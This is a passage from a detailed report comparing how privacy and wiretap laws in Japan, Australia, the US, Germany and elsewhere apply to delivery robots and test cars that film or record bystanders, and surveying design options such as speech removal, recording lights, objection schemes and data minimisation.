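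The reform matters more for how companies later use footage than for filming itself, because Japanese law already did not generally require consent to film people. A company has to specify why it uses personal information and, unless the purpose is obvious from the circumstances, announce it or notify people of it. A pedestrian can tell that a robot uses its camera to avoid her, but not that the company will use the video for training, so the company should announce that purpose too.

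A company normally needs consent to collect sensitive information, but a government order exempts facts that are plain from someone's appearance when the company sees or films them. A robot may therefore film a person in a wheelchair without asking. A company that pseudonymises its footage can also use it internally for a new purpose without consent.

A company needs consent mainly when it uses identifiable data beyond the stated purpose or gives them to somebody else. The exemption helps in these cases, and it rests on a new concept, the creation of statistical information. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), the bill required this to be the only use of the data, and only some AI development counted. A navigation model that learns how crowds move through a crossing would probably qualify, but a model that learns to recognise a regular customer probably wouldn't, because its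 output concerns a particular person.

IBA's *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research* describes two of the bill's conditions on sharing: public disclosure and a written agreement that limits the recipient to the statistical purpose. If the final regulations follow this model, a Japanese delivery company could give identifiable street video to an AI developer without asking the people in it. South Korea's approval does not by itself cover such sharing.

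While the bill was pending, IAPP stressed that the exemption was "not a free pass". Other parts of the reform are stricter. Tanaka and Wachi, two lawyers in Tokyo, pointed to tighter rules on biometric tracking and children's information. Companies that handle facial feature data will have to publicise certain facts about it, and people will be able to demand more easily that they stop. The reform also introduces administrative fines. Four opposition parties voted against it, arguing that it could still disadvantage the public.

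Japan's approach makes data easier to share and avoids the delay of case-by-case approval. But the contract restricting the developer is between two companies that both want to use the footage, and pedestrians cannot enforce it. Their protection will depend on how precisely the regulations define statistical use and how often the regulator checks compliance.

### Australia's general principles and the Bunnings case

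Under Australia's Privacy Act 1988, a company that can reasonably identify someone in its recordings has collected that person's personal information, even if it was filming something else. The company may collect only what it reasonably needs for its activities, by fair means, and must take reasonable steps to tell people about the collection. It needs consent to collect sensitive information, which includes health information and biometric templates, but usually not to record ordinary video of a pedestrian.

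Australia's Privacy Act exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less. A small robotics start-up might qualify, but it would lose the exemption if it gave personal information to others in exchange for a benefit without consent. Licensing identifiable street video could therefore bring the whole company under the Act.

In Australia, a company may train on footage recorded for navigation if the training is related to that original purpose and people would reasonably expect it. Serve's Australian terms repeat this test. In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, the regulator warned that many photographs and recordings of people contain sensitive information, so developers may need consent before taking them from the web or from somebody else's dataset. A company that licenses clips of people leaving a clinic would likely face the same objection.

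The litigation over Bunnings, a hardware chain, concerns a more intrusive technology, facial recognition. Between 2018 and 2021, the company scanned customers' faces at more than 60 stores and compared them with a list of people it considered a threat. If the system found no match, it deleted the scan within milliseconds. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner found that Bunnings had still collected sensitive information about everyone who walked in, without valid consent.

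Bunnings challenged the finding, and in February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal accepted that the company could scan faces without consent to deal with serious crime and protect staff from violence. But it upheld the findings that Bunnings had not informed customers properly.

In the Bunnings case, scanning faces counted as collection even though the scans were quickly deleted, a question the American court in Zellmer's case against Meta left open. A delivery robot that matched faces would therefore need consent or an exception in Australia, even if it deleted each scan at once. It could hardly rely on the exception that helped Bunnings, because training a navigation model does not protect shop staff from violence. A robot that only detects people is in a much better position.

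Since 10 June 2025, people in Australia have also been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy. They must show that someone intentionally or recklessly intruded on their seclusion or misused their information, where they could reasonably expect privacy. The public interest in their privacy must also outweigh competing interests such as safety. They do not have to prove they suffered damage.

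A few seconds of street video will rarely meet this test. A company that knew its robot kept filming patients through open doors and did nothing would be at much greater risk. The new right lets bystanders sue without relying on the regulator, but they have to find out about the footage and pay for the lawsuit. Australian law is less predictable for companies than a fixed rule on blurring, because so much depends on what is reasonable.

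### How the four approaches compare

China's car rules give the clearest protection to a pedestrian whose main fear is being recognized. South Korea's register is more helpful if she wants to know which companies train on original footage. Only Australia has a new right to sue specifically for serious invasions of privacy. Japan's reform most benefits developers who want to combine data from several sources. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026 and marks changes that have passed but are not yet in force as "later".

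| | Is consent needed? | Must recording be signalled? | May raw faces be used for training? | Can a bystander object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Not if the company signals the filming and the person does not refuse | Yes, by light, sound or sign | Yes for cars on temporary permits; robots need sandbox approval, or the Commission's approval later | Yes, to the filming, but it is hard to do in time |
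| China | Not for recording that driving safety requires; otherwise usually yes | Yes for cameras installed in public; unclear for moving robots | Not outside the car without consent | Yes in law, but rarely in practice |
| Japan | Usually not for filming; yes for most sharing, with an AI exemption later | The company must announce its purpose unless it is obvious | Yes, if the announced purpose covers it | Mainly if the use is unlawful or likely to harm them; more easily for facial feature data later |
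| Australia | Only for sensitive information | Reasonable steps to inform people | Yes, if training is a stated purpose or a related one people would expect; sensitive information needs consent | No general right, but they can complain or sue over a serious invasion |

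## Recording speech

A company that has settled what it may film must decide separately whether to record sound. Two friends on a park bench know that strangers can see them, but their conversation may still be private. Anyone close enough to listen is usually in view, so the friends can lower their voices or change the subject when somebody approaches. This precaution doesn't work against a microphone on a waiting robot, because nothing about the robot shows whether it is recording sound.

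Speech also reveals more than silent video, which shows that the friends met and perhaps that one of them was upset. A recording with sound may also include a diagnosis, a salary or gossip about a colleague who has never been near the robot.

### What robots use microphones for

Microphones on robots have four main uses. The first is voice commands, which may become more common. CMS describes a newer class of models that translate camera images and spoken instructions directly into movements. The second use is detecting sirens, since buildings can hide an approaching ambulance from a car's cameras. The third is recording evidence of damage, such as the moment somebody breaks a robot's lid. The fourth is letting a remote supervisor talk to a person whose way the robot is blocking.

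Robots seldom need sound to steer, as Serve's limits on its microphones in Australia suggest. The main exception is sirens, which a robot can detect without interpreting nearby speech.

### Federal law and quiet conversations

The federal wiretap statute of 1968 applies to companies as well as the police, so it can cover a robot operator that the Fourth Amendment does not. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, the statute protects an "oral communication", meaning speech by people who show that they expect nobody to intercept it, when the circumstances justify that expectation. Intercepting speech means acquiring its contents with a device, even if the device does not store them. A remote supervisor who listens through a robot's microphone could therefore break the law without recording anything.

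The same statute makes it a separate offence to use or disclose the contents of a conversation while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone intercepted it illegally. This matters to developers who train on recordings or license them to others. The statute defines contents as information about the substance or meaning of what people said, so a developer who trains a siren detector on an illegal recording has a better defence than one who trains a speech model on it.

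The U.S. Department of Justice's *Definitions*, a page of its manual for prosecutors, explains that people can normally expect privacy in their home or office, but not in a jail cell or an open field. A bench on a street is somewhere in between, and two decisions from 2016 show what can determine whether people can expect privacy in such a place.

FBI agents investigating rigged property auctions hid microphones outside a Californian courthouse, including one in a sprinkler box beside a bench. That microphone was ten to thirteen feet (three to four metres) from the usual auction spot, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Suppressing Electronic Surveillance Evidence Collected at San Mateo County Courthouse* (2016). The suspects had walked away from other people, whispered and stopped talking when anyone came near. The microphones also recorded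 two women discussing their love lives, who fell silent whenever somebody walked past. The judge excluded more than 200 hours of recordings, although the two sides generally agreed that the microphones were no more sensitive than a human ear.

Another judge of the same court allowed similar recordings from two other courthouses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 3* (2016) describes bidders who talked openly in groups of up to twelve, at normal volume and sometimes laughing, and who shouted over a jackhammer at a bus stop. Both judges considered how loudly people spoke, who could overhear them and what they did to keep the conversation private. An operator cannot know any of this before its robot stops beside a bench, so it has to plan for people whispering.

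### State laws on consent and notice

Federal law lets people record a conversation if they take part in it or a participant has agreed in advance, unless they record it to commit a crime or another wrong. According to *Project Veritas v. Schmidt*, a case page by the American free speech group FIRE, the vast majority of states likewise require only the consent of the person recording. About a dozen states, including California, Illinois and Florida, generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation.

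Whether a state requires consent from one party or from all parties matters less for robots than it seems to. In a one-party state, if a customer talks to a robot, the company can argue that it is a party to the conversation and that its own consent is enough. But the one-party rule does not help the company when its robot records two strangers talking on a bench, because the company is not a party to their conversation and neither of them has agreed to the recording.

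California Penal Code section 632 prohibits intentionally recording a "confidential communication" without the consent of all parties (FindLaw, 2025). A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants to confine it to those taking part. The section excludes conversations at public gatherings or where the parties may reasonably expect to be overheard or recorded. Offenders face a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment or both.

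In California, a conversation can be confidential even if its subject isn't secret. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), a woman had secretly taped her husband's phone calls with his son, some of which were only about when and where to meet. The California Supreme Court held that a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it, even if the other person might repeat it later. Victims could claim $5,000 or three times their actual damages, whichever was greater.

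Section 632 covers only intentional recording, so a robot company would have some basis for arguing that it was listening for sirens and picked up a conversation by accident. But in 1969 the same court held that intent includes knowing with substantial certainty that the equipment will record a confidential conversation. Although a single robot might record one by chance, a company that runs a thousand robots with open microphones all day can be practically certain that some will record confidential conversations.

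Oregon's law is stricter in that it applies whether or not the speakers could expect privacy, but milder in that the person recording only has to inform everyone in the conversation, not get their agreement. Project Veritas, a group known for undercover journalism, argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The full Ninth Circuit upheld it in *Project Veritas v. Michael Schmidt* (2025). The judges accepted that the group's recording was protected speech, but found that Oregon had a significant interest in letting people know when someone is recording them, including in cafés and parks.

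The judges reasoned that being recorded differs in kind from being overheard, because others can keep a recording indefinitely, edit it, spread it or use it to fake the speaker's voice. The two dissenters objected that the law also bans recording people who have no reason to expect privacy, such as a public official who shouts at a restaurant employee. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Decline to Hear Project Veritas Challenge of Oregon Law* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025. The ruling therefore stands, but the refusal does not mean the Court agreed with it.

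A delivery company would have a weaker free speech argument than Project Veritas had. The majority thought it far from obvious that routine footage from a shop's security camera counts as expression, and a microphone that runs by default is more like that camera than a reporter.

Oregon's law is also awkward for robot operators. It permits openly recording a private meeting if the other participants knew or should have known they were being recorded. But a state court ruled that a police officer's stop of a man in an alley was an encounter, not a meeting, and a judge might say the same of a robot that stops beside two people on a bench. The operator would then have to inform them before recording their conversation. The law does not cover silent video, so the simplest solution is to switch off the microphone.

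### Germany and Australia

Section 201 of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence to record another person's non-public speech without authority, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine. Using such a recording, passing it on, and listening in with an eavesdropping device are also offences. Speech is non-public if the speaker addresses a limited group, so two people talking on a city bench can be protected. It is unclear how far this protection extends when others can easily hear. In 2022, German courts reached different results over people who had recorded police officers speaking in public places.

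The offence requires intent, but under German law foreseeing the result and accepting it can count as intent. A ring buffer that an operator can justify for video may therefore still be unlawful for sound. Prosecution is less likely than one might expect from the penalty, because prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, who may never learn of the recording.

Australian states and territories have their own laws on listening devices. New South Wales prohibits knowingly using a device to record or listen to a private conversation, with exceptions for consent and for hearing one unintentionally. A conversation is not private there if the speakers should reasonably expect that someone might overhear it. Victoria lets participants record their own conversations without telling the others, whereas New South Wales generally does not. As in the United States, permission for participants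 to record is of little use to a robot's operator, because the robot is not a participant.

### When a voice becomes a voiceprint

A voice recording is personal data in Europe if somebody can reasonably identify the speaker. Software can make a voiceprint from the recording by measuring features of the voice, such as pitch and resonance, and turning them into numbers that it can compare with other recordings. Once it does, the rules for face scans also apply. Illinois may require written consent if the numbers could identify the speaker, and European law is stricter if the company uses them to identify someone.

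Companies can cross this line without meaning to. A robot that reacts to "stop" from anyone only needs to recognise the word, but one that obeys only its owner has to measure every voice it hears, including those of passers-by, to check whether it is the owner's. Transcription software that labels speakers "A" and "B" often measures voices too. As with software that tracks pedestrians, much depends on how soon it deletes the measurements.

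### A robot beside the bench

Suppose a delivery robot waits five minutes for a customer, three metres from a bench where two people are talking. At 150 words a minute, they say about 750 words in that time. Outdoors, their voices are roughly ten decibels quieter at the robot than they would be one metre away. Traffic might drown them out, but in a quiet square the microphone would probably pick up most of the conversation. The table compares four designs.

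| Design | What the company gets | Legal risk | Lost function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous recording | Up to the whole conversation | High, especially in Germany and Oregon, and elsewhere if the pair speak quietly | None |
| Event-triggered recording | Usually nothing; about 75 words if an event saves 30 seconds | Moderate, because the clip may contain private speech | Sound from before and after the clip |
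| Detection on the robot, with immediate discard | A signal such as "siren" or "wake word" | Low, if nobody can listen in and false alarms save nothing | Sound evidence, and recordings for improving the detector |
| No microphone | No sound | None from sound | Voice commands, spoken help, and warning of sirens out of sight |

Continuous audio recording does little to help a robot steer and captures the most speech, so it is very hard to justify. Event-triggered recording is better, but if it uses a ring buffer, which temporarily holds the most recent recording, a child's kick would also save what people nearby said before it. The operator could avoid this by buffering only video and starting the sound at the kick. The recording would then miss any spoken threat before the kick, but the video would still show who kicked the robot.

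CMS's list of proven privacy designs includes detecting a wake word on the robot instead of constantly streaming sound to the cloud. The robot analyses about a second of sound in temporary memory, then overwrites it. However, a misheard wake word can start a recording of two people on a nearby bench. A button that people hold while they speak avoids this problem.

How sound should be handled depends on the machine. A pavement robot can usually do without an open microphone, since it moves slowly and people can press a button to reach a supervisor. There is good reason for a driverless car to use microphones to detect sirens, but not to store the audio.

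### Removing speech from recordings

Some developers need real street sound, for example to find out why a detector misses sirens. Software can remove much of the speech from it. Nicolaou and Efstratiou (2026) tested this in *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities*, for microphones that monitor older people's daily activities. In an earlier project in care homes, the system switched off whenever it detected speech, so a radio could make it miss much of the day. The new model estimates which parts of the sound are speech, at each moment and pitch, and suppresses only those.

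When speech was five decibels louder than the background, a speech recogniser recovered 89 per cent of the words before speech was removed and 5.2 per cent afterwards. It would get 2.2 per cent right by chance. If the same rate held at the bench, it would recover about 39 of the 750 words, some of them by chance. Removing speech also made other sounds easier to recognise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for identifying activities rose from 0.233 to 0.574 on one dataset and from 0.178 to 0.661 on another. These tests used household and environmental sounds, so a robot developer would have to repeat them in traffic.

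The speakers also became harder to identify, but not anonymous. Nicolaou and Efstratiou tested software that checks whether two recordings come from the same person, set to wrongly accept strangers as often as it wrongly rejected the right person. After removal, both error rates were 40 to 45 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. The test did not cover attackers who retrain a recogniser on the processed sound. Earlier research had shown that this retraining can recover more speech.

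That earlier research, on a filter called Kirigami, also tested storing numerical features of the sound instead of the recording. Retrained speech recognisers turned common types of features into text with an error rate of about 44 per cent, low enough to reveal much of a conversation.

Tailleur, Lagrange and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Speech Content Privacy in Environmental Sound Recordings using Segment-wise Waveform Reversal*, mask speech by reversing short segments of it. Their software first finds the speech and separates it from the other sounds. A speech recogniser's word error rate was 97.9 per cent, while the accuracy of identifying other sounds fell by only 2.7 per cent. But the voices are still in the file. Someone who worked out where the segments begin might be able to reverse them again, and a voice may still be recognisable when played backwards.

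Another approach leaves the recording as it is. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes training audio language models to refuse, when instructed, to answer questions about bystanders. The training set has 75,000 questions, half of them about a bystander. This might stop a robot's assistant from repeating what the pair on the bench said, but anyone with access to the file could still play it.

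As with blurring, it matters when a company removes the speech. If it does so only later, in the cloud, it has already recorded the conversation, and deleting the words does not undo any offence it may have committed by recording them.

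## Telling passers-by and letting them refuse

People can refuse to be recorded only if they find out in time and have some way to respond. The law often requires operators to tell them, as in the EU and South Korea, but it doesn't settle which signals people notice or what effect a refusal has. The table lists eight methods, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Who finds out, and when | What refusing achieves | How it fails |
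|---|---|---|---|
| Web notice | People who search for it, usually afterwards | Whatever the operator grants by email | Few passers-by know whose robot it was |
| Label with a QR code | People close enough to scan it, after the camera has filmed them | The same, but the request reaches the right company | The robot drives on |
| Recording light | People who look at the robot while it records | Nothing, unless they turn away | Sunlight, small lamps, unclear meaning, blind passers-by |
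| Signs at the site | People who come in past a sign, beforehand | They can go elsewhere, if they have a choice | Hurry, language, no other route |
| Spoken notice | Most people within earshot, as recording starts | They can move away, or object if anyone is listening | Noise, deaf passers-by, constant interruption |
| Objection afterwards | People who already know | The operator deletes or blurs a clip | The operator has to find them in it |
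| Signal from the bystander | People who know the system | The camera blurs them before it stores anything | Short range, missed signals, no common standard |
| Prior individual consent | Everyone, before recording | The operator does not record them | Impossible in a passing crowd |

### Notice is not consent

The first five methods only give notice, so an operator can use them to fulfil its duty to inform people without getting anyone's consent. Consent counts only if people understood what they were agreeing to, could have refused without losing much, and did something to show that they agreed. European law does not treat silence as consent.

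A detailed web notice can reach almost none of the people being filmed. IAV, a German engineering company, films streets from test cars to develop automated driving. Its web notice, *Datenschutzhinweise Entwicklungsfahrten* (2025), is eight pages long, in German and English. It warns that the cameras may pick up faces, number plates and the names beside doorbells, and that IAV may share data with universities and customers. But pedestrians can look this up only if they know that the passing car is IAV's. The English version also says it covers data from visits to the company's websites, apparently in a sentence left over from another document.

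A label on the robot at least lets passers-by identify which company to contact. But scanning a QR code takes several seconds, and a robot that meets a pedestrian head-on has passed by then. A large fleet number and a short web address would help more, because people can remember them and write to the company later with the time and place.

A recording light reaches people sooner, but many do not trust it. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 525 people in China about glasses with built-in cameras, 232 as current or potential wearers and 293 as bystanders. Only 41.3 per cent of the bystanders and 35.3 per cent of the wearers considered the small light on such glasses sufficient. Respondents complained that the lights are easy to overlook or cover up, cannot be seen in bright surroundings, and mean nothing to people who don't know the product.

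A robot could carry a much bigger recording light, but if it records by default, the light is always on, and people learn only what they could have guessed from seeing the robot. A light would be more useful if it came on only when the robot stores video, not when it merely uses its cameras to steer. Even then, with a ring buffer, the light would come on too late, because the saved clip includes the seconds before the event that triggered the saving.

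Sound was the most popular addition in the survey, with support from 71.7 per cent of bystanders and 58.6 per cent of wearers. It also reaches blind people and those facing the other way. However, a delivery robot that announced every recording on a shopping street would make announcements all day, and people would soon ignore them. Wang and colleagues also interviewed ten researchers and designers and ten users of camera glasses, in pairs, about twelve privacy measures. Half of the researchers and designers chose audio alerts for places such as offices, where fewer people are present and speaking up is normal. For public spaces, 80 per cent of both groups chose a ring of lights, mainly because more complex measures seemed impractical in a crowd.

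These answers come from a highly educated sample, and most concern imagined situations. Glasses also differ from robots because a bystander can ask the wearer to stop recording. One interviewee asked, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?" This concern is even more pressing when a robot has nobody beside it to ask.

### Why walking past a sign proves little

Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, studied how two cleaning robots moved among passengers at a large European airport. They filmed for six hours with two handheld cameras and, during one session, with a 360-degree camera on the larger robot. Many hundreds of people appeared in the recordings, and the researchers did not consider it feasible to ask each of them for consent. They were filming to analyse the encounters rather than to train a robot, but a company filming for training would have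 the same problem.

Instead, the team made the filming obvious. They wore signs with a camera symbol, the words "recording for research" and a university logo. The robot carried a similar sign next to its camera. Nobody approached them to discuss the recording or asked to withdraw.

Passengers were unusually well placed to refuse, since any of them could see and speak to whoever was filming. Even so, their silence could mean that they didn't mind, hadn't read the signs or were in a hurry. The same was true of the people who walked past the robot on the university walkways. In one scene, the larger robot drove at a gap in a café queue, and the people waiting moved aside to make room for it. They could have avoided its camera only by giving up their places.

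Brown and colleagues relied on research guidelines that don't require consent for filming in public places, rather than treating the silence as consent. They blurred faces in the extracts they published and did not keep the camera on people who seemed uncomfortable. Moving the camera away may have protected more people than the signs did, but a robot with a fixed camera does nothing similar.

The survey on camera glasses suggests why so few refusals reach an operator. Depending on the situation, 65 to 90 per cent of bystanders said they would do something if they noticed the glasses recording. Between 52 and 80 per cent would avoid the camera, 26 to 51 per cent would ask the wearer to stop, and at most 13 per cent would complain to an authority. People tend to do less than they predict in surveys, and the airport results fit that. But if avoiding the camera is the most common way of refusing,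 a company that counts only complaints will miss most refusals.

The visitors who read the sign in the Glasgow church and left without using the robot are just as hard to interpret. An operator that wants better evidence could stop a random sample of people after its robot has passed and ask whether they noticed the sign, what they thought it meant and whether they would have refused. The operator would learn whether the notice works, and would learn more about what people expect than it could from counting complaints, though the answers would not amount to consent from everyone else.

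### Objecting afterwards: Street View in Germany

Google's Street View, which shows photographs of streets online, led to one of the largest tests of whether letting people object protects them. Before launching it in 20 German cities in 2010, Google let residents ask it to blur their homes. It had accepted such requests since April 2009, and in August 2010 it added an online form because the authorities insisted. After politicians criticised the deadline for requests, Google extended the remaining time from four weeks to eight, according to AP's *Google bends to German privacy concerns* (2010).

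TechRadar's *Less than 3 per cent of Germans opted-out of Street View* reports 244,237 requests among 8,458,084 households, or 2.89 per cent. eWeek's *Google Says 3% of German Households to Block Street View* reports that two out of three people who opted out used the online form. The Local reported that Google hired 200 people to process the requests individually, or about 1,200 requests each. Google still warned that some homes whose residents had opted out would be visible at launch because the process was so complex.

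According to AP's *Google* (2010), Peter Schaar, then head of Germany's federal data protection authority, took the high number of objections as a sign that citizens wanted to decide which data about themselves appeared online. Others stressed how few people had opted out. Objecting took effort, so the 2.89 per cent of households that did so is closer to a minimum for how many minded. The remaining 97 per cent included people who liked Street View, people who had not heard of the deadline and people who never got round to writing.

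A visible refusal can also attract the attention that someone hoped to avoid. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* recounts that a few supporters of Street View looked for blurred houses and threw eggs at them.

The scheme nonetheless worked fairly well for houses, because a house has a fixed address. Its residents can describe it in one line, Google can find it without learning anything else about them, and they can check the result online. None of this is true of a pedestrian. The model letter from Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority (ULD), *Widerspruch gegen Speicherung und Veröffentlichung von Aufnahmen durch „Google Street View“* (2010), objects to pictures of the sender, their cars and their home, but has space only for details of the property.

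A later model letter, in Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Keine Fotos bei Google Street View und Apple Look Around* (2024), can cover people as well as houses. The city's consumer advice centre asks for a street address to identify a house, and for the date, approximate time, place and, if necessary, clothing and distinguishing features to identify a person. It also warns that an old objection to pictures of a home doesn't cover new pictures. Repeating an objection is a nuisance when a camera car comes round every few years, but a commuter who passes one company's delivery robots four times each workday would have to send twenty letters a week.

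Companies also rarely publish robot footage, so people cannot look themselves up in it. Blurring only a published copy would not help them much either, because developers train on the stored files. German officials recognised this problem early, and in 2009 Google agreed to make people, cars and homes unrecognisable in its unpublished originals too if the people affected asked.

### When refusing requires recognition

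To honour an objection, the operator has to find the person in the footage, preferably without identifying them.

Face recognition would be the most convenient way to let passers-by refuse, but also the worst. In some proposed systems, people who don't want to be filmed upload a picture of their face, and the camera blurs them whenever it finds a match. A company using such a system would hold biometric data on everyone who had refused. Its robots would also have to measure every other passer-by's face to check whether they were on the list. A researcher whom Wang and colleagues interviewed objected to a similar idea for online platforms because it would create "an extremely dangerous dataset".

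European law avoids part of this problem. If a company cannot identify the people in its footage, it does not have to collect more data about them just to answer requests. IAV relies on this rule and says it has to act on a request only if the person supplies details such as the exact time and place of the recording. It promises to delete these details afterwards unless it needs them as proof or the law requires it to keep them. Waymo's British form for access requests works similarly.

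The company can use the time and place to find a clip, but the clip may show eleven people. The company could ask the woman who is objecting for a photograph, or what she was wearing. Deleting the whole clip would be simpler, because nobody would have to pick her out, and the company would lose little footage. A fleet that covers a million miles a month at walking pace could produce about 38 million half-minute clips, so even 100,000 deletions a month would remove less than 0.3 per cent of them. If somebody else needs the clip, for example as evidence of a collision, the company could keep it for that purpose and exclude it from training.

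False requests are a smaller problem if they only lead to a deletion. *Neuerungen bei Google Street View* (August 2026), by Saxony-Anhalt's data protection commissioner, reports that Google now demands proof of address before it blurs a house, to prevent mistaken or abusive requests. Google cannot reverse the blurring because it deletes the original images, so owners had to live with blurring that others had requested. The commissioner advises people to black out everything on their proof of address except the address and date. A robot company has less reason to demand proof before deleting footage, because nobody depends on a particular half-minute of training footage. It should check requests for copies much more strictly, since a stalker could make one.

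Another solution is to remove everyone's identifying details without waiting for them to ask. Hamburg University of Technology records its campus with a research robot called Laura. According to the university's *Datenschutzhinweise nach Art. 13 Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (2024), staff take out the robot's hard disk immediately after each run, irreversibly pixelate the images and delete the originals. People may object, but most will not find the email address before the originals are deleted. Pixelating the images also protects people who never object.

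A right to object remains useful after automatic blurring because people can still be recognisable. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the annual report of Hamburg's data protection authority, describes complaints from people who recognised themselves or their children in Street View despite blurred faces. One person, shown near their workplace, complained that Google had not blurred their whole body in time. The authority holds that Google must automatically make faces unrecognisable and promptly blur the entire person on request.

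In a few cases, regulators do not require operators to offer a right to object. The French regulator, CNIL (2024), lets operators exclude this right for cameras that only produce statistics, if they keep no images and the results are aggregated and anonymous. A robot that only counted pedestrians might meet these conditions, but one that stored clips for training would not.

The Street View experience also suggests letting people object on behalf of a place. A clinic, a women's refuge or the residents of a street could ask a robot company not to store anything recorded nearby, and the company could use location data to comply without recognising anyone. In the interviews on camera glasses, automatic shut-off in sensitive zones got the highest scores for protecting privacy, 6.8 out of 7 from the researchers and designers and 6.0 from the users. Satellite positioning cannot distinguish between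 floors of a building, but this matters less on a pavement. The zones should cover whole blocks, because a gap around a single front door would draw attention to it, as blurring did to houses on Street View.

### Signalling to the camera

In *BLINDSPOT*, Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025) built a system that lets bystanders tell a camera directly whether to blur their faces. It runs on an ordinary smartphone, needs no register of faces and blurs faces before storing or sending the picture. They compared a hand gesture, a small light that flashes a coded message, and a tag that uses ultra-wideband radio, which can measure distance and direction precisely, as ways to signal that choice.

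| | Hand gesture | Flashing light | Radio tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a person refuses | Swipes a hand across their face | Wears a light that sends the code | Sends a command from the tag |
| Range in the tests | 3 metres | 10 metres | 10 metres |
| Accuracy, one person standing in normal indoor light | 90 to 100% | 85 to 100% | 85 to 100% |
| Accuracy, six people moving | 82.5% | 81.7% | 90% |
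| Typical delay | 0.2 seconds | 0.65 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Cost to the bystander | None | Low | High |

Each result for a single person rests on only 20 attempts, so small differences mean little. Gestures are free and fast but work only at close range. With six people moving, they also produced changes that nobody had asked for in about 9 per cent of trials, while the light and the tag produced none. The light was less accurate in bright surroundings, falling to 65 per cent at ten metres. The researchers measured 1,000 lux in that test, and direct sunlight can be about a hundred times brighter, so the light might do even worse on a sunny pavement.

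Pavement encounters are also short. A pedestrian and a robot approaching each other at walking pace cover the last three metres in about one second, which is barely enough time to notice the camera and raise a hand. A radio tag detected at ten metres would allow about three and a half seconds, but the system would need two of those to respond. To make up for the short time, a robot could hold the video in temporary memory until the person has passed, then blur them from the start of the clip.

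Any system of this kind has to make sure that a signal comes from the person it affects. Suppose a man has had his face blurred, and a stranger steps between him and the camera and makes the gesture for removing the blur. Simple software might match the stranger's hand to the man's face and expose him. This is called an impersonation attack, though it can also happen by accident in a crowd. To prevent it, the researchers' system estimates how far away the face and the hand are from their sizes in the image, and ignores the gesture if the two distances differ by more than 10 per cent. It would ignore a hand one and a half metres away if the face was three metres away. When the signal comes from a light instead of a hand, the system estimates the light's distance from the size of the bright spot in the image. When it comes from a tag, the system uses the distance measured by radio.

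This check should stop an attacker standing well in front of the victim, but it is probably weaker against one right beside them. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou did not test attackers who fake or replay the radio signal. Their phone began to fall behind when it processed more than about eight faces at once, whereas a robot at a busy crossing may have forty people in view. No common standard exists, so a tag that works with one company's cameras would not work with another's.

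Five people tried all three methods, and four preferred the tag because nobody could see them using it. Similarly, in the interviews on camera glasses, none of the ten users chose gestures for public spaces, and one objected that gestures transfer "the burden to the victim". That is a fair objection to the whole approach, because someone who does not want to be in training data would have to buy a device, carry it everywhere and trust every company to obey it, while the company that benefits from the data would have to do much less.

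### Asking a city, an owner or a panel

When an operator cannot ask every individual for consent, it can ask someone with authority over the place. Brown and colleagues had written permission from the authority that manages the airport, and the cleaning staff who guided them consented individually. *Privacy*, from HRI Value Compass, an online guide to values in human-robot interaction, likewise describes consent as spread across the people who use a robot, the bystanders it affects and the institutions that deploy it.

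Unlike a pedestrian, an institution can read the contract, inspect a sample of the footage and enforce conditions like those in a city permit. But it cannot consent for the people recorded, and its interests may differ from theirs. The airport authority already ran extensive video surveillance, and a shopping centre may get cheaper deliveries in return for access. A city council is more accountable, though it may want to attract robotics companies, and commuters from elsewhere cannot vote in its elections.

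A community panel could represent passers-by more directly. Oakland, California, has a Privacy Advisory Commission of residents that reviews surveillance technology before city departments may use it. A similar panel for delivery robots would need to include the people the robots affect most, such as wheelchair users, street vendors and parents from a school on the route. It would also need the power to reject or at least delay a plan, since a company could otherwise present a meeting with the panel as approval. Individuals would still need a way to object, because a panel cannot consent for a woman hiding from her former partner.

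### Paying people to take part

Individual consent is realistic if the operator chooses whom to record. Facebook did this for Casual Conversations, a 2021 collection of more than 45,000 videos for testing whether AI works equally well for different groups. It paid the 3,011 participants, who had agreed to have their videos used this way. A robot company could hire forty people for a day to cross a closed street with pushchairs, dogs and shopping bags. At $25 an hour, eight hours would cost $8,000 in wages. Participants can ask questions beforehand, and the company can contact them if it later wants to use the footage for something else.

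Volunteers in a staged recording session may not behave like passers-by. They expect the robot, so they are less likely to freeze in front of it or step into its path while looking at a phone. They may also be younger and fitter than the public, and staged scenes contain only the surprises that someone planned. The company can recruit more widely and let participants move around for hours without instructions, but it will probably still miss some rare behaviour.

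A company could use tags like those in *BLINDSPOT* to record paid participants on real streets. The robot would blur everyone except people with a registered tag. Strangers would still affect how the participants move, but the company would not store the strangers' faces. If a participant's tag failed, the company would lose a few seconds of usable video, whereas if a tag that signals refusal failed, it would store the face of someone who said no.

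## Capturing and keeping less

Most people who pass a robot will never wear a tag or send an objection, so their main protection is data minimisation, collecting and keeping only what is needed for the stated purpose. A company can minimise data at every step between the camera and the trained model, but each measure removes information its engineers might have used.

| Choice | What it protects | What it costs |
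|---|---|---|
| Lower resolution at the sensor | Faces, screens and documents | Small and distant objects become harder to recognise |
| Processing on the robot | Everyone whose images it discards | A capable on-board computer, and footage for finding faults |
| Event-triggered clips | Everyone who passes when nothing happens | Ordinary behaviour, and problems without a trigger |
| Blurring before storage | Faces that the detector finds | Gaze and expression, and objects blurred by mistake |
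| Synthetic faces or bodies | Faces, and to some extent clothing and build | Far more computing, and invented details in the training data |
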